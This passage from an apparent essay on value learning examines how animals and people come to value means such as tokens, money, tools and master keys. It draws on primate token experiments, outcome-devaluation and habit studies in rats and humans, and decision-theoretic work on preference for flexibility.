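Another result is harder to explain with a single stored value for a chip. When Moos had no chips, he almost always lifted the handle at least 100 times in ten minutes. When Wolfe gave him 30 chips beforehand, he lifted it 13 times, and repeated tests came out the same way. The with-and-without rule can explain this if another grape matters less to an animal that can already buy thirty. But an agent that had stored one value for "getting a chip" would have worked equally hard in both cases. To behave like Moos, it would need separate values for getting a chip when it has none and when it already has many.

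Wolfe later added blue chips that bought two grapes, red ones that bought a drink of water, and yellow ones that bought a ride home on the experimenter's shoulders. Thirsty animals chose the red chips over the white and blue ones. When the experimenter put a white rat on the floor beside a female chimpanzee called Bula, she seized a yellow chip, put it in the slot by the door and jumped on his back.

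*Natural History* called this an elementary use of symbols. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner disagreed with that kind of interpretation. In *Cumulative Record*, he reports conditioning a rat to behave much like a chimpanzee using poker chips in a vending machine, to show that conditioning could explain the behaviour. His rat shows that an animal can learn to exchange tokens without any higher mental process, but not that the chimpanzees learned the same way. A thirsty animal's choice of the red chip is compatible with either view, because if thirst is part of the state, the animal may simply have stored a high value for red chips in the thirsty state.

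Brosnan and de Waal (2005) cite Wolfe's work, a 1937 study by Cowles, and a more recent study as evidence that chimpanzees connect a food's value with a token and respond to the two similarly. In their own barter experiment, the best strategy was to hand back the token that matched the food on offer. The chimpanzees did not do this, and neither had capuchin monkeys in an earlier study. An agent would fail in the same way if it had stored how good each token was but not which food it stood for, or if it knew which food each token stood for but had not understood the rules of the exchange.

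Researchers later extended this work to other species, including rats in the 1960s and 1970s, and Hackenberg reviewed the laboratory studies in 2009. According to *Token Reinforcement*, a blog post from ABAI, an international association of behaviour analysts, practitioners use tokens widely but researchers have done little research on how they work. Teachers, for instance, give pupils tokens for good behaviour, which the pupils later exchange for treats or privileges. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) cites meta-analyses that found large effects in classrooms. It also cites a review of 96 articles on such schemes, only 18 of which fully described the main parts of the procedure. In one pilot study, pupils became more engaged when a token game gave rewards unpredictably, which should produce larger prediction errors. The study didn't measure those errors, so its result is consistent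 with the temporal-difference account but doesn't confirm it.

Tokens have become a convenient laboratory tool. In *Inhibitory Control, Shifting, and Working Memory Updating Domains form Cognitive Phenotypes* (2026), primates collected green circles in a bar on a screen and got water when the bar was full. The researchers could take back tokens, but not water the animals had already drunk, so using tokens let them study losses as well as gains.

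### Choosing between foods and choosing between tokens

If a token's value comes from the food it buys, an animal that prefers pistachios to pineapple should prefer the pistachio token to the pineapple token. Addessi, Mancini and colleagues (2008), in *Preference Transitivity and Symbolic Representation in Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella)*, tested this with five capuchins and checked whether the monkeys' preferences satisfied transitivity, one of the four conditions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

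For each monkey, the researchers chose three foods, which we can call A, B and C in order of preference. They offered different amounts of two foods on sliding trays and let the monkey pull one tray towards it. The relative value of two foods is the ratio of amounts at which the monkey chooses each equally often. If preferences are transitive, multiplying the ratio for A and B by the ratio for B and C should give the ratio for A and C. In one session, a piece of A was worth 0.9 pieces of B, and a piece of B was worth 2.4 pieces of C. A piece of A should therefore have been worth about 2.2 pieces of C, and it was. The ratios passed this test in 23 of the 24 sessions where the researchers could measure all three.

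Each monkey then learned to exchange green chips, black plastic tubes and brass hooks for its three foods, one kind of token at a time. In 13 of the 25 sessions with tokens, the researchers could not measure all the ratios because the monkey always chose the same token from at least one pair. In the other 12 sessions, the ratios were consistent with transitivity. Nine of these 12 came from two monkeys, and one monkey contributed none.

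The monkeys may have been consistent despite the failed measurements. In one session, token A was worth 2.8 of token B, and token B was worth 4.3 of token C, so if the monkey's preferences were transitive, A was worth about 12 of C. The monkey never saw more than six Cs against one A, and always took the A. That behavior fits transitive preferences but doesn't confirm them.

The monkeys also showed stronger preferences when choosing between tokens than between the foods themselves, treating the preferred item as worth more of the other one. Addessi and colleagues doubted that the effort of remembering what each token bought was the cause, since that should have made the choices noisier, and they found no measurable increase in noise. They suggested that the monkeys may have focused on the better kind of token and neglected the number of tokens, much as a model can distract small children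 from what it stands for.

The experiment could not rule out a simpler explanation, that the monkeys discounted food they would receive later. They had to exchange their tokens one at a time, taking a few seconds over each. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 per exchange, six tokens are worth only 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁵ ≈ 4.7 times as much as one. A monkey that discounts later food would therefore need more low-value tokens in return for giving up a high-value one, even if it understood what each token was worth.

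Addessi and colleagues concluded that capuchins treat tokens as symbols and that their behaviour did not come from conditioning alone. The monkeys' transitive preferences are weak evidence for this. Any agent that stores one number per token and picks the larger total will have transitive preferences, because "larger than" is a transitive relation. The experiment does show that monkeys can compare values they learned separately, and four of the five did so consistently from their first session with tokens.

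### Why store values at all

Working everything out afresh would keep an agent from being misled by outdated stored values, but the philosopher John Pollock argues in *Evaluative Cognition* that no agent in a complicated world could do it. If only 300 facts matter to what an agent should do, and each is either true or false, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible states. That is about 10⁹⁰, far more than the estimated 10⁷⁸ elementary particles in the universe. An agent could not list these states, let alone work out the best action in each.

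Pollock argues that storing a ranking of possible situations from best to worst would not help either, since it would have to include far too many combinations. He proposes storing numbers for separate features and adding them up when needed. With 150 features that can each be present or absent, he counts about 300 entries, instead of 2³⁰⁰ in a ranking. The 2³⁰⁰ figure includes contradictory combinations, but there are still about 10⁷¹ without them. Adding only works if the agent stores how good each feature is. If it knows only that A is better than B and B is better than C, it can't tell whether B and C together are better than A.

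Adding values gives the wrong answer for the key and the map, which are worth 10 together and nothing apart. Pollock's agent handles such cases by storing a separate value for the combination. Where it has no stored value, it assumes that values add up. His example is vanilla ice cream, which gets a lower value right after a dill pickle. When two stored combinations overlap, the agent adds their values and subtracts the value of the shared part. If the key alone were instead worth 2 as a curiosity, the key and the map 10, and the key and its antique case 5, then all three would be worth 10 + 5 − 2 = 13. The method saves space only if most features do not interact. Pollock defends that assumption as a reasonable default for any agent that has to reason about causes from incomplete information.

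Pollock thinks that in people these entries are likings for kinds of situation, such as eating Greek food. They record how much a feature has tended, over time, to add to a general feeling of satisfaction with one's situation. This feeling works roughly like reward, and the liking like the value function, although he sees no reason to discount later satisfaction. At first, the feeling depends on things like hunger, thirst and pain, which need no concepts. Nobody is born with the concept of democracy, or presumably of money, so a person has to acquire the concept before conditioning can attach value to it.

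A liking can therefore be wrong. Pollock describes a woman who travels abroad for years and says she likes it, but has not yet noticed that she never enjoys her trips. Her liking works like a belief that travel makes her happy, and we can criticise it on the same evidence we would use against that belief.

Pollock's argument shows that an agent has to store some values, but not that it has to store one for every means. The owner of the chest needed to consider only a few possibilities to work out what her key was worth, because she already had a value for the jewels. Similarly, Pollock's own agent judges a plan by working out a few ways the plan might go and using stored values for the features of each. The point at which an agent stops calculating and relies on stored values may vary with how much time it has and how much is at stake.

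### Learning what money is worth

Pollock's agent has to sense how much it likes its situation. Pollock accepts that people can't find a number for this by introspection, but thinks they can sense something like an amount, just as they can see that one line is twice as long as another without measuring either. Srivastava, Vul and Schrater, in *Magnitude-sensitive preference formation* (2014), doubt that people have any such inner scale of value. They cite an experiment in which the price people would pay to avoid the same electric shock depended on how much money the experimenters had given them and on which other shock they were comparing it with. In another experiment, people who tasted the same wine liked it more when the label showed a higher price.

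Their alternative is an agent that remembers which options it has met and which of them it preferred, grouped by the kind of situation. To apply this to money, they assume that people who know how to use it prefer more to less. An infant, they note, might prefer the one-dollar bill for its picture. The value of an amount *m\** is then the proportion of amounts the person has met that are no larger:

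$$D(m^{*}) = \int_{0}^{m^{*}} p(m)\,dm$$

where *p(m)* describes how often the person has come across each amount *m*, in all situations together.

For example, suppose someone has met ten amounts: £1, £1, £2, £2, £3, £5, £8, £10, £20 and £50. Six of them are no larger than £5, so £5 has a value of 0.6. £10 has a value of 0.8, £20 has 0.9 and £50 has 1. Going from £5 to £10 adds 0.2, but going from £10 to £20 adds only 0.1, although the increase is twice as large. Each extra pound matters less because people meet small amounts more often than large ones.

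This person will also avoid some fair bets. If she can choose between £5 for certain and a coin toss for £10 or nothing, the toss has an average value of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4, so she takes the £5. Srivastava and colleagues compared their model with 35 experiments in which groups of 70 to 100 people chose between a gamble and a safe amount. In 34 of them, the predicted proportion choosing the gamble was within one standard deviation of the actual proportion.

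The model fits the data well, partly because the researchers fitted the distribution of amounts to the data, used an existing formula for how people distort probabilities, and assumed that people choose at random a quarter of the time. As they acknowledge, their own formula in effect gives money an ordinary utility function, so an economist who started with a function of the same shape would make the same predictions. We therefore can't tell from the experiments whether people have an inner scale. The model also assumes that people want more money, so it doesn't explain why they want any, which was the original puzzle. The temporal-difference rule explains how an agent could start to want money, but only if the agent already has a number for how good its food is.

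In both accounts, past experience sets the value of money, which would make people slow to adjust when prices change. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this happens during rapid inflation and when people change currencies. If every price and wage doubled overnight, £20 would buy what £10 bought yesterday, but the person in the example would still value £20 at 0.9 until she had seen enough of the new prices.

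### What one number leaves out

A stored value is a weighted average of past outcomes. With a learning rate of 0.5, the latest trip counts for half of the door's value, the one before it for a quarter, and the one before that for an eighth. A lower learning rate spreads the weight over more trips. If there is food behind the door four days in five, the door's value will settle around 8, even if the agent knows nothing about probabilities.

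But an average can be wrong on every trip. Suppose the food is worth 10 when the agent is hungry and 2 when it is nearly full, and the agent is hungry on half of its trips. If the learning rate is low, the door's value will stay close to 6. The agent could store one value for each condition, as Moos may have done for being rich and being poor. However, each new condition of this kind doubles the number of values to learn, and the agent would have no value for a combination it had never experienced.

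Sudden changes are a bigger problem. Suppose the values have settled at 9 for the key and 10 for the door after many trips, and someone takes the food away. On the next trip, the agent goes from holding the key to the door, which it still values at 10, so the key's value stays at 9. It then finds the food gone, and the door's value falls to 5. The key's value falls to 6.75 on the second trip and 4.5 on the third. If the agent keeps making the trip, both values eventually approach 0, so this rule alone can't explain why someone would stay attached to a token that has long been useless.

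The agent's wants may also change while the food stays where it is. If the agent has just eaten its fill somewhere else, or if the same food made it ill yesterday in another room, the key is no longer worth fetching. The stored value is still 9, because the agent has not gone from the key to the food since its wants changed. An agent that relied on this number would still fetch the key. Psychologists test whether animals do the same using a procedure called outcome devaluation.

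## Goal-directed value: worth that changes when the goal changes

A rat that has just eaten its fill has no use for a lever that delivers food. If it stops pressing before it has any new experience with the lever, it must have worked out what a press would produce and how much it now wants that. The value the rat gives the lever on this basis is the lever's goal-directed value.

Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, give two conditions for calling behaviour goal-directed. The animal must know what its action leads to, and it must want that result at the time of acting. We can express both conditions by applying the with-and-without rule to an action *a* with one possible outcome *o*:

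$$G(a) = \bigl[\,P(o \mid a) - P(o \mid \text{not } a)\,\bigr] \times u(o)$$

The part in brackets is how much more likely the action makes the outcome, and *u(o)* is how much the agent wants the outcome now. Suppose a rat gets food with probability 0.6 if it presses a lever and never gets food otherwise, and the food is worth 10 to it. Pressing is then worth (0.6 − 0) × 10 = 6. If the rat loses its appetite, *u(o)* falls to 0 and so does the value of pressing. If instead food starts to arrive with probability 0.9 when the rat doesn't press, pressing is worth (0.6 − 0.9) × 10 = −3. Psychologists test for goal-directed value by making one of these changes and checking whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

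### Spoiling the food

Outcome devaluation changes *u(o)*. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. They then gave half the rats an aversion to the food they had pressed for and the other half an aversion to the other food. According to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Adams and Dickinson created the aversion by following the food several times with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill.

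Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything. If it had, a rat could have learned within a few presses that the lever now produced something disgusting, and its stored value for pressing would have fallen in the ordinary way. The rats with an aversion to the food they had earned pressed less than the others. Illness alone can't explain this, because both groups had acquired an aversion to a food, and later tests confirmed that the aversions were about equally strong. The rats must have known which food the lever produced, and a single stored number for pressing doesn't include that information.

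Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, describe an experiment in which rats learned two actions, each of which earned a different food. After the experimenters spoiled one food, the rats cut back on the action that had produced it, even though they had practised both actions extensively. Some researchers attributed the remaining presses to habit, since the rats often didn't stop completely, but Eder and Dignath point out that the rats may have been checking whether the lever still worked, or may still have liked the food a little.

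### What practice changes

Many psychologists believe that behaviour starts out goal-directed and becomes habitual with practice, so that overtrained animals no longer respond to devaluation. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, found this pattern using both tests. Their 27 mice pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. After the same basic training, some had two more daily sessions and others had seven. Before the first test, mice in both groups could drink one of the flavours freely for 45 minutes. The briefly trained mice pressed less after filling up on the flavour the lever produced than after filling up on the other one. The overtrained mice pressed about equally either way.

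In the second test, the drink came every 20 seconds unless the mouse pressed the lever, which restarted the 20-second wait. The overtrained mice pressed more than the others and so got fewer drinks. But when the researchers suppressed activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits, overtrained mice responded to both changes. This suggests that practice had not erased what the mice knew about the lever.

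The number of repetitions does not reliably predict when habits form. In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, Bouton (2021) reports that rats in one procedure formed a habit after about 360 rewarded presses, while rats in another were still goal-directed after about 1,054. In the second procedure, a tone signalled when pressing could earn food, but only about half of the tones led to food. When every tone led to food, the rats formed a habit. Bouton suggests that animals attend less to what they are doing once the reward is predictable. However, when the signal was the lever sliding into the box, rats formed habits whether or not every signal led to food.

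Other results are just as hard to fit to a simple rule. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi et al. (2017) found that rats responded to devaluation after eight days of training but not after two or sixteen. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022), rats that worked for alcohol still responded to devaluation after at least 100 sessions. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025), rats responded to devaluation when food became available about every 90 seconds but not when it did so about every 15 seconds, though the faster schedule also gave them more food.

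The evidence for people is weaker. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who had pressed keys for snacks over three days kept pressing for a snack after they had just eaten their fill of it, while people with one day of training cut back. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* (2024) describes the effect of overtraining as repeatedly replicated in animals and humans, which seems to overstate the human evidence. In *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026), Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues list three studies that failed to reproduce the 2009 result, including *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), whose subtitle refers to five failures.

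In two of those studies, most people had kept pressing after either amount of training, and the researchers concluded that one day was enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. So they used money and devalued one of the two outcomes by turning it into a loss. Fifty-five participants trained for one day and 52 for three. The extra training made no difference, and most people adjusted to the change. Those who kept pressing for the devalued outcome were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions.

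Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, tried the other test. Their participants earned coins by pressing a key when a shape was on the screen. In each second, a press brought coins with probability 0.6, and not pressing brought nothing. Participants practised with one shape for 24 two-minute blocks and with another for six. Then, without warning, not pressing began to bring coins with probability 0.9. In the first of three experiments, with 50 people, the rate of pressing fell from 0.90 to 0.38 per second for the shape practised longer and from 0.88 to 0.36 for the other. None of the three experiments found an effect of practice.

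Habits do seem to appear when people have to act quickly. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025), overtraining biased people towards the old response when they answered within about 0.5 to 1 second, but the bias had largely gone by 2.5 to 3 seconds. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) adds that everyday habits take weeks or months to form, far longer than most laboratory training. The failures therefore show only that people with a few days' practice and time to think can usually take account of what they now want, not that people lack habits.

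### Tasting the food again

A rat that knows what the lever produces also has to know how much it wants that food. In some experiments, a change in hunger affected lever pressing only if the rat had already eaten the food in its new state. *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation* (Lopez and Paredes-Olay, 1999) describes a 1992 study in which Bernard Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for an unfamiliar food and then tested them when they were hungry. They pressed no more than before unless they had previously eaten that food while hungry. Similarly, rats trained while hungry kept pressing when full unless they had eaten the food while full.

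Anthony Dickinson and Balleine called this *incentive learning*. On their theory, an animal learns how good a food or drink is in a given bodily state by consuming it in that state, and uses that knowledge when it decides whether to work for more. In the formula, the rat stores a value of *u(o)* for each state in which it has tried the food. If it has only tried the food when full, it still uses that value when hungry. Even goal-directed value may therefore depend on a stored value at the end of the chain.

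Lopez and Paredes-Olay found the same for thirst. They let rats drink a flavoured solution either when thirsty or when not, and then trained them all to press a lever for it when they were not thirsty. In a test where the lever delivered nothing, thirst increased pressing only in rats that had previously drunk the solution when thirsty. In a further experiment, each rat had drunk one solution when thirsty and another when not. Given a choice of two levers while thirsty, the rats preferred the one that had produced the solution they had drunk when thirsty. General excitement from thirst can't explain that preference.

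Illness gave less consistent results. In several of Balleine and Dickinson's experiments, rats that had been made ill once after drinking sugar water did not press less until they had tasted it again. But the American psychologist Robert Rescorla found that rats pressed less without another taste. Balleine and colleagues noticed that their own rats had to press the lever and then push open a panel to reach the reward, while Rescorla's needed no second action.

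To test whether this mattered, they trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, or the reverse. After a single session with sugar water as the reward, half the rats were immediately injected with lithium chloride, which made them ill. The other half got the injection six hours later, too late to link the illness to the sugar water. In the next day's test, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as much. In another experiment, all the rats were made ill immediately after the session, and half of them later tasted the sugar water again. Tasting it again reduced the first action but had no further effect on the second.

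If the two actions were fetching a key and turning it in a lock, such a rat would keep fetching the key but be less willing to turn it. Balleine and colleagues explain this by proposing two processes. Cues close to the reward attract or repel the animal directly, and their effect changes as soon as the reward's value does. Earlier actions depend on how good the reward was when the animal last tried it. This explanation fits the results, but it means that outcome devaluation tests can give different results for different actions in the same chain.

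### The salt lever

In an experiment reported in 2013, the psychologists Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge slid a lever into a cage just before squirting extremely salty water into the rats' mouths. The rats learned to keep away from the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to deplete the rats' bodies of sodium, a state the animals had never been in. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached it and nibbled it, although they had not tasted the salty water since losing the sodium.

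The temporal-difference rule can't produce this on its own, because the lever's stored value was negative and nothing had happened to update it. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), which covers similar experiments, proposes that the brain adjusts a cue's learned value to the body's current state each time the animal meets the cue. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) traces this idea to the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates, who held that a cue for food takes on some of the food's appeal and, like food, is more attractive to a hungry animal. The adjustment can't simply multiply the old value by the strength of the appetite, because a negative number multiplied by a positive one stays negative.

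*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) instead adds a measure of how far the body is from its ideal balance. Suppose a squirt of salt water raises a rat's sodium by 3 units, and the rat's reward is how much closer this brings it to the ideal level. A rat already at the ideal level ends up 3 units away, so its reward is −3, while a rat that is 8 units short ends up 5 units short, so its reward is 3. This explains why salt becomes good when the rat is short of sodium. But the lever can become attractive before the next squirt only if the rat remembers that the lever goes with salt, which is some of the knowledge that goal-directed value requires.

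These rats did not need incentive learning, perhaps because approaching a cue differs from working for a reward, as the experiments with two actions suggest. Another possible reason is that rats have an inborn readiness to seek the taste of salt when they lack sodium, whereas a well-fed rat can't learn from the taste of an unfamiliar pellet how good it would be when hungry.

Some evidence favours the second explanation. Dolan and Dayan describe thirsty rats that learned to press a lever for either water or a salty solution. When the experimenters later deprived them of salt, the rats trained with the salty solution pressed more, although the lever now delivered nothing. These rats were pressing a lever, not just approaching a cue. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia* (2020) also reports that rats' responding for salt can change even if they have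 never been short of it before. However, Balleine and colleagues could reply that pressing the lever was the last action before the reward, and that they would also expect an immediate change in that action.

### Does the click outlive the food?

In all these experiments, researchers measured what animals did to get food or drink, or how they reacted to a cue for it. To find out whether a means has a stored value of its own, we need to see whether an animal will work for the means after it stops wanting the end. Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005) tested this in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation of the unconditioned stimulus*.

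*On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) describes the procedure. Rats first learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then paired the sugar water with lithium chloride, so that the rats no longer wanted it. Finally, the rats got a lever that produced only the cue, and they still pressed it. If they had valued the cue only because they expected sugar water to follow, they should have had no reason to press.

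Peter Holland and Rescorla had found something similar in 1975 with a longer chain. In experiments of this kind, an animal first learns that a light comes before food and then, with no food given, that a tone comes before the light. When the experimenters devalued the food, the animals stopped reacting to the light as a signal for food, but they still reacted to the tone. The tone seems to have acquired a value from the light that no longer depended on the food. As Rigoli notes, nobody has yet tested whether animals would also work to produce the tone after the food was devalued.

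In Holland and Rescorla's experiment, the light stopped producing its usual reaction, but in Parkinson and colleagues' experiment, rats worked for a similar cue. Rigoli concludes that such a cue has value both as a means of getting food and in its own right. Individual animals also differ. *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity of Sign- and Goal-Tracking Rats* (2020) compares rats that approach a lever signalling food with rats that go to the food cup. After brief training, the lever still attracted the lever-approaching rats when they were full, while the food-cup rats lost interest. After longer training, the lever-approaching rats responded to devaluation by overfeeding but not to devaluation by illness.

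Rigoli takes the result of Parkinson and colleagues as proof that the cue had become an end for the rats. The result doesn't prove this, because an outdated stored value would have the same effect, at least for a while. When the sugar water is spoiled away from the cue, the temporal-difference rule has no new information for updating the cue's value. The experiment does show that a means can keep a value that its end no longer justifies.

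### Burning chairs and choosing the worst

A person stranded on an island might burn a wooden chair to signal for help, but a metal one would be more useful as an anchor. Castegnetti, Zurita and De Martino (2021), in *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior*, asked 30 people to rate 120 everyday objects on how useful each would be for starting a fire, how useful it would be for anchoring a boat, and how much money it was worth. The average correlation between the ratings for the two goals was only 0.12.

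The next day, in a brain scanner, the participants chose between pairs of objects while the goal kept switching. The difference in usefulness for the current goal strongly predicted their choices, with a regression coefficient of 4.71. The coefficient for the other goal was −0.11, indistinguishable from zero, and money value made no difference either. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that researchers associate with value, rose with the chosen object's advantage for the current goal but showed no sign of tracking its advantage for the other goal or its money value.

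Castegnetti and colleagues reasonably conclude that value in this area depends on the goal, but the participants had already rated every object for both goals. Someone who stored 240 ratings and looked up the right two would make the same choices as someone who worked out each object's usefulness anew. Testing the participants on a third goal they had not thought about before would have made it easier to tell which they were doing.

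Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value*, separated usefulness for a goal from liking in another way. In each of two studies, about 30 people rated consumer goods and then chose from sets of four. In some blocks they chose the item they liked best, and in others the one they liked least. Earlier studies had found that people choose faster when all the options are good, and researchers had often attributed this to the prospect of reward.

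Participants answered faster when choosing the best item if the set as a whole was better, but a better set slowed them by about as much when they were choosing the worst. Options that suited the task sped people up. A follow-up study in which participants received one of the products gave the same result.

In the second study's brain scans, activity in the brain's value network, which includes the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, depended on how much better the chosen item suited the task than the others did. A disliked item could therefore produce a strong signal when the task was to find the worst. But activity also depended on how much people liked the set as a whole, whatever the task. People who pick out the worst item have not come to want it, so we cannot infer from a strong signal in this network alone that someone wants what they chose, either as a means or as an end.

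Experiments with made-up currencies come closer to money. Eder and Dignath describe one in which people learned which symbols went with which currencies, and which keys to press to earn them. Seeing a symbol made people work harder for the matching currency. When the experimenters made one currency worthless, its symbol lost much of this effect, but doubling the value of another currency did not strengthen its symbol's effect. If the effect followed the current worth of the money, the doubling should have strengthened it.

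### Ravens that save tools

An animal that saves a tool for the next day seems to have worked out what the tool will be good for. In 2006, Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call reported that bonobos and orangutans saved tools for later use. Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported the same of ravens in 2017. The ravens had learned to open a box of food with a tool and to exchange a token for food. When the box was out of reach, they picked the tool from among other objects, then used it when the box came back, in some tests 17 hours later. They also chose the tool over a smaller piece of food they could have eaten at once. Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that ravens plan for the future.

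Johan Lind challenged this in 2018 with a computer model that learns only by association. The model stores a value for each response to a thing and a value for the thing itself, and updates both based on what happens next, much as the temporal-difference rule does. Like the animals, the simulated learners first used the tool to get food, which gave the tool a high stored value. In simulations of both studies, the model chose the tool over the other objects and reproduced the main patterns in the results.

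Suppose the tool has a stored value of 8 and the small piece of food a value of 2. The learner takes the tool without representing the box or the next day. If it counts time in events instead of hours, the long wait makes no difference, because the next relevant event is the return of the box. The same reasoning would also explain why the chimpanzees in Wolfe's experiment worked for chips they could not spend until the following day.

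The ravens also took account of how soon they could use the tool. A single stored value for the tool can't explain that, though a learner might store one value for when the box is there and another for when it isn't. Lind's simulations show only that these experiments can't rule out that ravens and apes learn by association alone. Outcome devaluation would be a better test. If the experimenters let a raven eat its fill of the food in the box, or showed it that the box no longer opened, a raven that was planning should lose interest in the tool before using it again.

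### Values in the way possibilities are divided

Whether stored values can explain the ravens' learning depends partly on whether the ravens treat "tool with box" and "tool without box" as separate states. Similarly, the rats in the incentive learning experiments behaved as if food were the same thing whether they were hungry or full, until they had tried it both ways. In reinforcement learning, the set of situations that an agent tells apart is its *state space*, and researchers usually choose it before the agent starts to learn.

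The philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that an agent's values lie partly in this division, because what an agent cares about can show in which possibilities it distinguishes. For humans and other animals, she argues, neither the rewards an agent assigns to outcomes nor the expected values it assigns to actions give a complete account of its values.

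Suppose two agents often come across old keys. Half the keys are brass and open a chest of jewels worth 10, and half are iron and open nothing. One agent represents holding any key as a single state, and learns that it is worth 5 on average. The other separates brass from iron and learns values of 10 and 0. Both agents assign the same reward to the jewels, have had the same experiences and use the same learning rule. Yet the first would pay 3 for an iron key and the second would pay nothing.

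The first agent arguably has the same values as the second and has just made a mistake about keys. This seems right here, where a finer division would get both agents more of what they want. It is less clear for someone who has never distinguished a gift from a purchase, or a borrowed tool from a stolen one. She can't value one differently from the other, and a stronger desire for what the tool can do would only make her want both more.

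## Money and master keys: valuing a range of options

A master key opens every door in a building, but its owner may need only one. If she knows she will want only the wine cellar, the master key is worth no more to her than the cellar key. If she doesn't yet know which room she will need, the master key may be worth more than any single key. Money works the same way on a larger scale, because people can hold it without deciding what to buy.

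Economists value such things by treating them as menus, or sets of options from which the agent will choose later. The cellar key gives its owner a menu with one room on it, and the master key gives her a menu of every room in the building. A £20 note gives her a menu of all the baskets of goods that cost £20 or less.

### Kreps's theorem

Suppose a diner is offered one of three vouchers for a meal next month: one for fish, one for chicken, and one for whichever she prefers on the night. She thinks she is equally likely to be in either of two moods. In one, fish is worth 4 to her and chicken 1, and in the other, these values are reversed. The fish voucher is therefore worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, and so is the chicken voucher. With the open voucher she gets the dish she prefers in either mood, so it is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.

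Expected utility over the diner's future tastes gives the right ranking because we find the best dish for each mood before taking the average. We can't explain her ranking by giving each dish a single fixed utility and scoring each voucher by its best dish. If fish has utility *f* and chicken *c*, the open voucher scores the larger of the two, so it ties with at least one of the other vouchers, but she strictly prefers it to both.

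The American economist David Kreps worked out when preferences over menus have an explanation of this kind. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered an agent who can rank all the menus made from a finite list of options. Besides completeness and transitivity, he assumed two axioms:

- **Preference for flexibility.** A menu is at least as good as any menu that contains only some of its options.
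- **Redundant options stay redundant.** If adding certain options to a menu makes it no better, adding them to a larger menu that includes the first one makes that no better either.

Suppose the restaurant also serves an omelette worth 2 to the diner in either mood. Adding it to the open voucher gains her nothing, because she would always choose fish or chicken instead. The second axiom then requires that the omelette also add nothing to a menu of fish, chicken and steak. It can still improve a smaller menu. Adding it to the fish voucher raises the voucher's value from 2.5 to 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.

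Kreps proved that an agent's preferences satisfy these conditions if and only if there is a set *S* of possible future tastes, with a utility *U(b, s)* for each option *b* under each taste *s*, such that she ranks every menu *x* by

$$V(x) = \sum_{s \in S} \max_{b \in x} U(b,s)$$

The formula has no separate term for probabilities because *U* already includes them. For the diner, *U* is 0.5 × 4 = 2 for the dish that suits her mood and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the other. Neither axiom involves moods or probabilities, but anyone who satisfies both behaves as if she had a list of possible future tastes and expected to choose the best option for whichever taste she ended up with.

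The axioms assume that the agent will pick just one option from the menu. Suppose instead that she can use everything in a drawer. Adding a key to a drawer that contains only string makes it no better, but adding the key to one with string and a treasure map may make it much better, which violates the second axiom. We can fix this by listing "the key and the map together" as a separate option. For the same reason, the options on the menu that money offers have to be whole baskets of goods.

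### Which tastes, and how likely

Kreps's formula can often fit the same preferences with quite different lists of tastes. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, give the example of someone choosing among menus of three dishes who always prefers a longer menu to a shorter one. Two sets of tastes explain this equally well:

| | Taste 1 | Taste 2 | Taste 3 | Taste A | Taste B | Taste C |
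|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dish | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second dish | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Third dish | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

With tastes 1 to 3, menus of one, two and three dishes have values of 4, 5 and 6. With tastes A to C, the values are 3, 5 and 6. Both sets of tastes rank longer menus higher, yet they have no taste in common, because every taste in the first set has a tie between two dishes and none in the second does.

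Dekel and his co-authors solved this by allowing lotteries on the menu. Suppose the menu offers the first dish or a coin toss between the second and third. Someone with tastes 1 to 3 values this menu at 5, with or without an added coin toss between the first and second dishes. For someone with tastes A to C, adding that coin toss raises the menu's value from 4.5 to 5, because with taste B it is better than anything else on the menu. We can therefore tell the two people apart by whether they would pay for the extra option.

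Dekel and colleagues proved that if the set of tastes is finite and each taste obeys expected utility theory, only one set fits an agent's preferences over such menus. This lets us compare people. If one person values extra options whenever another does, her set must include every taste for which the other wants flexibility.

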